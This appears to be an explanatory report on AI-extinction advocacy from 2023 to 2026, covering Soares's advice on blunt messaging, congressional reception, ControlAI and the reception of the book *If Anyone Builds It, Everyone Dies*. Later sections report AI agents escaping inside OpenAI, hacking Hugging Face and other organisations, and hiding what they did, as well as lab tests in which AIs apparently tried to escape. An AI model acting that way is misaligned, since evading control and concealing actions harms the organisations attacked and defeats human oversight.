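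The congressional staffers Wasil met mostly didn't plan to do anything about the risk of extinction. They were often glad that someone else was thinking about it, and didn't expect their member of Congress to take it up. Wasil counted about four who both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. He also warned that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so he gave more weight to actions, such as introducing him to colleagues or sending him drafts.

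Wasil hadn't followed Soares's advice. He usually mentioned loss of control over AI as one of several dangers, and later said he would emphasise it more if he held the meetings again. His meetings suggest that staffers would have tolerated a blunter message, but not that it would have moved them to act, since the usual obstacle was that they had many other priorities.

The Center for AI Policy's experience is harder for Soares to explain. This small Washington group spoke frankly about catastrophic risk and held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years. Staffers tended to give it "blank stares" and end the meeting quickly if it raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research. But when the group asked for mandatory safety audits, they listened, invited it back to meet more senior colleagues and sometimes asked it to suggest changes to their bills. The group thought a worldwide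 halt would protect people better, if governments could agree on one and enforce it, but saw no way to help bring that about.

Soares's advice is mainly about naming the danger, and the center did name it. But staffers wouldn't discuss the remedy, a pause, which is the main aim of MIRI's strategy. An advocate could follow Soares's advice fully, convince a staffer that AI might kill everyone, and still find the staffer unwilling to discuss a pause.

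The center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money, so its closure is weak evidence of how officials received it. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former staff member blames the closure on the group's hiring mistakes and on funders who set the bar for advocacy too high, and says nobody really knows how much impact the center had. The writer still wants a successor that talks openly about catastrophe instead of choosing "more immediately palatable language".

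The best evidence for Soares's argument comes from Britain. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, asks politicians to sign a statement that mentions extinction in its first sentence. Staffers and MPs who saw it early on said nobody would sign. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the group had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, and that one in three had signed. By February 2026 it had more than 100 supporters, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026).

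A signature is better evidence than a polite meeting or private praise, because a politician may have to defend it. But the statement is milder than Soares's examples. Its signers say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but they don't ask for a halt.

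García Martínez started with the experts. She expected that if she simply told politicians AI could cause extinction, they would ask how, and she didn't think she had the authority to convince them on her own. Showing them the list of signatories first made them want to know why such people were worried. Soares also recommends pointing to the experts, but the method fits Shlegeris's advice just as well, since it doesn't assume that the listener finds the danger obvious.

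Some of the politicians later went further. In December 2025, MPs called for a ban on superintelligence for the foreseeable future, and in January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties, that would give the government binding powers to deal with catastrophic AI risk. The Commons had not considered it at the time. This suggests that advocates can start with a fairly moderate request and move to a stronger one, provided they are open about the risk of extinction from the start.

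ControlAI has also taken the stronger request to Washington. Since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on extinction and the need for a global ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Policy got blank stares when it made much the same request, and we can't tell from the number of briefings whether ControlAI had a better reception.

Only one of the accounts describes someone deliberately trying the milder approach and giving it up. A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that organises protests, had hoped to recruit people over issues such as copyright and persuade them about the risk of extinction later. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. The campaigner now thinks PauseAI should put extinction first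 in everything it does. This supports Soares's claim that milder worries aren't always easier to sell, although the artists might not have responded to a message about extinction either.

### Why officials became more receptive

Even if blunt advocates were doing better by 2025, their bluntness may not have been the reason. Shlegeris thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If he is right, Soares gave his advice at a good time and wrongly credited bluntness for the better reception.

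Soares replied that staffers had been receptive when he met them in the summer of 2023, and that his dinner with the elected official took place before AI releases such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's changed the discussion in Washington. This doesn't answer the objection, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out before any of those meetings. A better reply was that, in his experience, stories about AI systems that cheat and hide it, or experiments in which they avoid being shut down, seemed to move people at least as much as gains in ability did. Somebody had to show members of Congress those examples, and he guessed that the bluntest advocates had done the most good.

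The reader who remembered the resistance of 2023 gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. This reader said that the mainstream press had hardly mentioned it, but that everyone in the relevant government circles had read it by the end of that year.

García Martínez names two causes of the support in Britain besides her own group's work: sexualised deepfakes had made some parliamentarians doubt that existing laws were adequate, and AI was visibly changing everyday life. Signatures also became easier to get after the first ten or so. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign when they saw people they trusted on the list.

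## The book's reception and what followed, September 2025 to December 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale on 16 September 2025. In their Carnegie podcast that month, Bateman and Soares went through its argument, which starts from the claim that modern AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Engineers understand the process that tunes a network's numbers but not the result, much as a breeder can breed animals without understanding their DNA. A system made this way ends up with drives nobody chose. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligence would take what people need to live, with no more malice than builders feel toward the ants under a new skyscraper. Researchers can learn from their failures only while AIs are too weak to escape, so the first attempt at a superintelligence has to work.

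Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop the race to superintelligence and to monitor advanced chips so that nobody restarts it. Soares told Bateman that people could keep chatbots, self-driving cars and narrow medical AI, and that countries that were behind could catch up to today's level. If a country broke the agreement, the others would try sabotage before force. His example of sabotage was Stuxnet, the virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme.

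Bateman asked what would happen if the offender had nuclear weapons. Soares answered that countries should make clear in advance that they fear superintelligence at least as much as nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. He thought this would make war less likely. Bateman pointed out that Stuxnet had only delayed Iran, and that Israel and the United States later attacked the country. Soares agreed that sabotage was a delaying action, and said that countries would start with such actions.

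MIRI (2025) published an annotated draft treaty on the book's website at launch and later published a fuller draft agreement. In December, MIRI was only beginning to work out which laws and technical steps would have to come before chip monitoring.

### How well it sold

Yudkowsky and Soares's book made the *New York Times* bestseller list dated 5 October 2025. It was number 7 in nonfiction for print and e-books combined and number 8 among hardcovers, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*.

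The book did not make Publishers Weekly's (2025) top ten nonfiction hardcovers in its first week on sale. This is compatible with its *New York Times* ranking because the *Times* lists advice books and cookbooks separately, and they took up half of the Publishers Weekly top ten. In its second week, the book was also missing from the 25 titles in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025). The last of those sold 3,694 copies, so the book must have sold fewer hardcovers than that in the American shops the list covers. Kamala Harris's new book sold 170,124 copies that week.

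These figures leave out e-books, audiobooks and foreign sales, but they suggest that the book sold well for only a week or two and was not widely read by the general public. It did better with critics, and both the *New Yorker* and the *Guardian* listed it among the best books of 2025. MIRI said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned, as MIRI had expected, because it wanted to raise an alarm rather than make money.

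Far more people probably heard the argument through interviews. Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, Sam Harris's podcast and the political show *Breaking Points*, among others, and MIRI counted millions of views.

### What the reviewers objected to

MIRI reported that journalists often either called the book a must-read or dismissed it. The *Guardian*'s reviewer, whom Currier (2025) quotes in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, took a mixed view. Yudkowsky and Soares list disasters that people played down, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. The reviewer responded with predicted disasters that never happened, such as Malthus's population apocalypse and the Y2K computer bug, and recalled that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But the reviewer added that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

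Soares told Bateman that people sometimes ask him what happened to the hole in the ozone layer, and that the answer is that governments banned the chemicals responsible. This answers part of the criticism, since some predicted disasters are averted because people listen to the warnings. But the nanotechnology disaster Yudkowsky predicted for 2010 never happened even though nobody acted to prevent it, so that prediction still counts against his judgment.

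Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk* magazine was more hostile. Collier wrote that the AI Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 was hand-coded, and that for years he was highly skeptical of neural networks. Although AI then developed in a completely different way, Collier argued, he and Soares "come to the exact same conclusions they always have". Collier also thought that growing an AI might make it safer, because today's systems learn from human-written text, which carries human values and habits of thought.

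Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sabien said that the type of AI had never been central to Yudkowsky's argument. In Sabien's view, any system able to end all wars or take humanity to the stars would be very hard to make safe, and harder still if nobody understood how it worked. Sabien compared this to knowing that a chess engine will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. Sabien also said the book's online supplement had exhaustively addressed the objection about human text before Collier raised it.

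If Sabien is right, Yudkowsky had no need to change his conclusion when the technology changed. But then it is hard to see what new facts about the technology would change it. The AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, makes this complaint in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, which calls the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

Sabien answered such complaints by saying that several of MIRI's predictions were already coming true, including that AIs would deceive people, hack and develop drives of their own. Soares was more careful with the same evidence, telling Bateman that AIs had apparently tried to escape in laboratory tests but might have been playing a role.

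Another commenter on the forum accused Sabien of defending an easier claim than the one in the book's title. The commenter argued that even if it is hard to make a superintelligence safe, it may not be nearly certain that everyone dies. An AI might win and then make a deal with us, or it might care about nothing and do what we tell it to. Sabien denied that the two claims conflicted and warned against relying too much on what one can imagine. That is good advice, but it also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, since nobody has seen a superintelligence.

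Bateman said that much of the field agrees superintelligence could kill everyone, but that most researchers want to solve the problem rather than stop. Soares replied that many of these people put the chance of disaster at around 25%, and that if a bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing, we would close it and build a better one. In his view, most of them would welcome a halt but consider it impossible.

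This is probably Soares's best argument for anyone who finds the title overconfident, because it holds even if the risk is much lower than the title implies. It doesn't show that a halt is achievable, and Bateman, who had taken part in talks on rules for cyber operations, said that monitoring and enforcement very often stall such agreements.

### Amodei's charge of a backlash

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that when worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". He said they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought this had made a backlash inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, he wrote, politicians were mostly thinking about AI's opportunities, although the real danger was much closer. He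 wanted limited rules for now, and stronger ones if better evidence of danger turned up.

Amodei named nobody, and the years he complained about came before the book. But Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, with its line about airstrikes on data centers, fits his description well. MIRI staff objected that readers couldn't check the charge without names. They also thought Amodei's own pessimism about an agreement with China was a better example of a self-fulfilling belief than anything MIRI had said.

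Amodei had called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. MIRI doesn't hold that belief, and in December 2025 it wrote that the situation was "not hopeless" because governments could still prevent anyone from building superintelligence. It does believe that disaster is nearly certain if somebody builds superintelligence with today's methods. Amodei rejects that claim too, as "a vague conceptual argument" mistaken for proof. In his experience, AI models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. He still considers the danger real, since some of those personalities could be destructive.

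Yudkowsky had answered the complaint about tone before the book came out. "Will some people be turned off? Maybe," he told Albergotti in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025). But he thought somebody had to say what was happening and see how the world responded.

Amodei was right that interest had faded. Introducing Soares on a 2026 podcast, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, the host said that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". The host's explanation was that people had started using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties, and he didn't blame alarmists. Amodei offers no evidence that blunt campaigners did more to change the mood than this everyday use did.

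### The forecast for the end of 2025

In June 2025, Soares wrote in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that there was a "real chance" that politicians, journalists and people's neighbours would be taking the danger of extinction seriously by the end of the year. That forecast could be right even if this didn't happen, so we can only check how far opinion had moved by then.

Some politicians were there already. At a House hearing in June 2025, three months before the book, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*. The hearing was supposed to be about competition with China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever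 a person can.)

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public wanted it. This was close to what MIRI was asking for. The statement shows that prominent people were now willing to sign such a demand, though not that governments were paying attention to it.

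The best evidence of how members of Congress viewed AGI is Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI*, published in mid-January 2026. Roe had one AI model look up every member's public statements and another score them. Roughly 20 of the 535 members took AGI seriously, and about a third of those seemed to worry mainly about losing a race to China. The search found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members. Roe spot-checked the scores and found them reasonable but noisy.

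A few members of Congress were as blunt as Soares could have wanted. Representative Brad Sherman compared humanity's prospects to those of the Neanderthals after our ancestors arrived. But many of the quotations are undated, and at least one member's interest went back to 2023, so the list is weak evidence of how many people changed their minds in 2025.

Other reports from that winter suggest that most of Congress had not. In *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, Mollenkamp described a committee chairman's talk in January of an arms race with China as routine. Senator Josh Hawley, one of the loudest Republican critics of AI, was counting on children's safety, jobs and rising costs to win over his party, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Axios reported the same month that Democrats were arguing over workers, tech billionaires and data centers. In February,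 House Democrat Liccardo (2026) replied to colleagues who wanted to slow AI development, writing in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* that no amount of regulation would stop it.

The evidence about journalists is mixed. MIRI said in December that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, while the podcast host thought everyone had moved on. MIRI's evidence about the neighbours came from its staff's conversations with friends and strangers, who seemed more aware of the problem than before. Soares had told Bateman in September that a few House members were starting to speak up, but at the end of the year there was still little appetite for a halt. Most of what he hoped for happened, but about nine months late.

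### Soares in 2026

Soares kept giving talks and interviews. In February the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hosted him at the University of Texas at Austin for a talk and questions, which Aaronson (2026) expected to be "extremely lively". In September he went on Tucker Carlson's show. The Russian state broadcaster RT en Español reported in *Experto explica a Tucker Carlson por qué hay tanto empeño en crear* (2026) that he told Carlson AI developers hope to compress a thousand years of technological progress into two, starting with cures for cancer and then ageing. He said things must get fairly crazy once AIs can do their own AI research and run robot factories.

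In a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares recounted how AI agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the incident was worse than the company had first implied. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that about 700 agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and that many of them tried to hide what they had done.

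Soares said the attack gave him hope because it showed people parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm. The attack supports the claim that AIs develop aims their makers didn't intend and will act together on them, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could stop them. The programmer Armin Ronacher noted that people could still turn these systems off once they found them. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) wrote that he didn't think agents were anywhere close to copying themselves onto other computers to survive, although he thought it possible.

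In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted a warning on X. According to Gioino, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two earlier, and Soares had suggested organising colleagues instead of quitting. Soares said afterwards, "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice."

Soares gave that account in October on a podcast with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Thompson asked whether humanity would probably be gone within ten years, and Soares replied that he saw a better than even chance that "we don't have a decade". A year earlier, according to RT en Español, he had put the chance of extinction at 95% or more if the world continued on its current path. That estimate had no deadline and assumed that nobody changed course, so the two estimates are compatible.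 But he had become more definite about timing since September 2025, when he told Bateman that superintelligence might come that year or take ten years, and that he could say only that it would probably take less than twenty.

He also spoke more freely about force. He told Thompson he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centers if those data centers had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. He said that with an unlimited budget, he would buy the chip supply chain and refuse to sell.

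### What changed minds in Congress

By November 2026, far more members of Congress were talking about catastrophic risk from AI. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators in the incoming Congress and 120 House members whose statements took the risk seriously. An AI model did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked nearly every senator but was less thorough with the House. The count isn't directly comparable with Roe's, which was about AGI rather than catastrophic risk and covered a different membership. Even so, differences in method are unlikely to explain the whole increase from about 20 to 162.

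MIRI said in December 2025 that various members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but that it remained to be seen whether they would act. It named none of them, and people often praise a book when talking to its authors' colleagues. Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. Roe described him that month as someone who took both AGI and its dangers seriously, but he may well have done so before reading the book. *Today might be my last birthday*, written by an advocate, says that the book's endorsements make it easier to get officials' attention, as do the 2023 statement on extinction and Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize.

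When members of Congress explained their alarm in public, they mostly pointed to hacking by AI models rather than to the book. In April 2026 Representative Eli Crane asked a panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes lawmakers at that meeting worrying about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had restricted who could use it. In August the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released a letter asking the Speaker to hold hearings with the heads of the AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic had said that their test models had hacked other organisations.

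Coxon's resignation brought the subject to a much wider public. Within days, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) reported criticism of Congress for ignoring insiders' warnings. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited that week's warnings and the "rogue collusive AI agents". LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, linked the new proposals in Congress to fears of losing control after the cyber incidents. At the end of the month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, used the Hugging Face attack to explain the danger to a Senate subcommittee (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

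Soares had no part in the hacking and advised against the resignation, so the two events that did most to bring his message to Congress would almost certainly have happened without the book. The book may have helped people make sense of them. Senator Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat "for years" from companies and researchers, so he already had an explanation when the agents broke loose. But he didn't mention Soares or the book, and many other people in California could have told him about the threat.

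The warning has spread further than the proposed remedy. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do about the danger. MIRI had been proposing an international halt since January 2024, but the people with power mostly favoured milder measures. Amodei published an essay on pacing the frontier, and Ronacher notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon said they wanted to pace it too. Schiff's most promising suggestion was to put independent monitors inside the companies. Amram thought that Congress could be persuaded to act in 2027, especially if there were further warning shots or "another Coxon-level media event".
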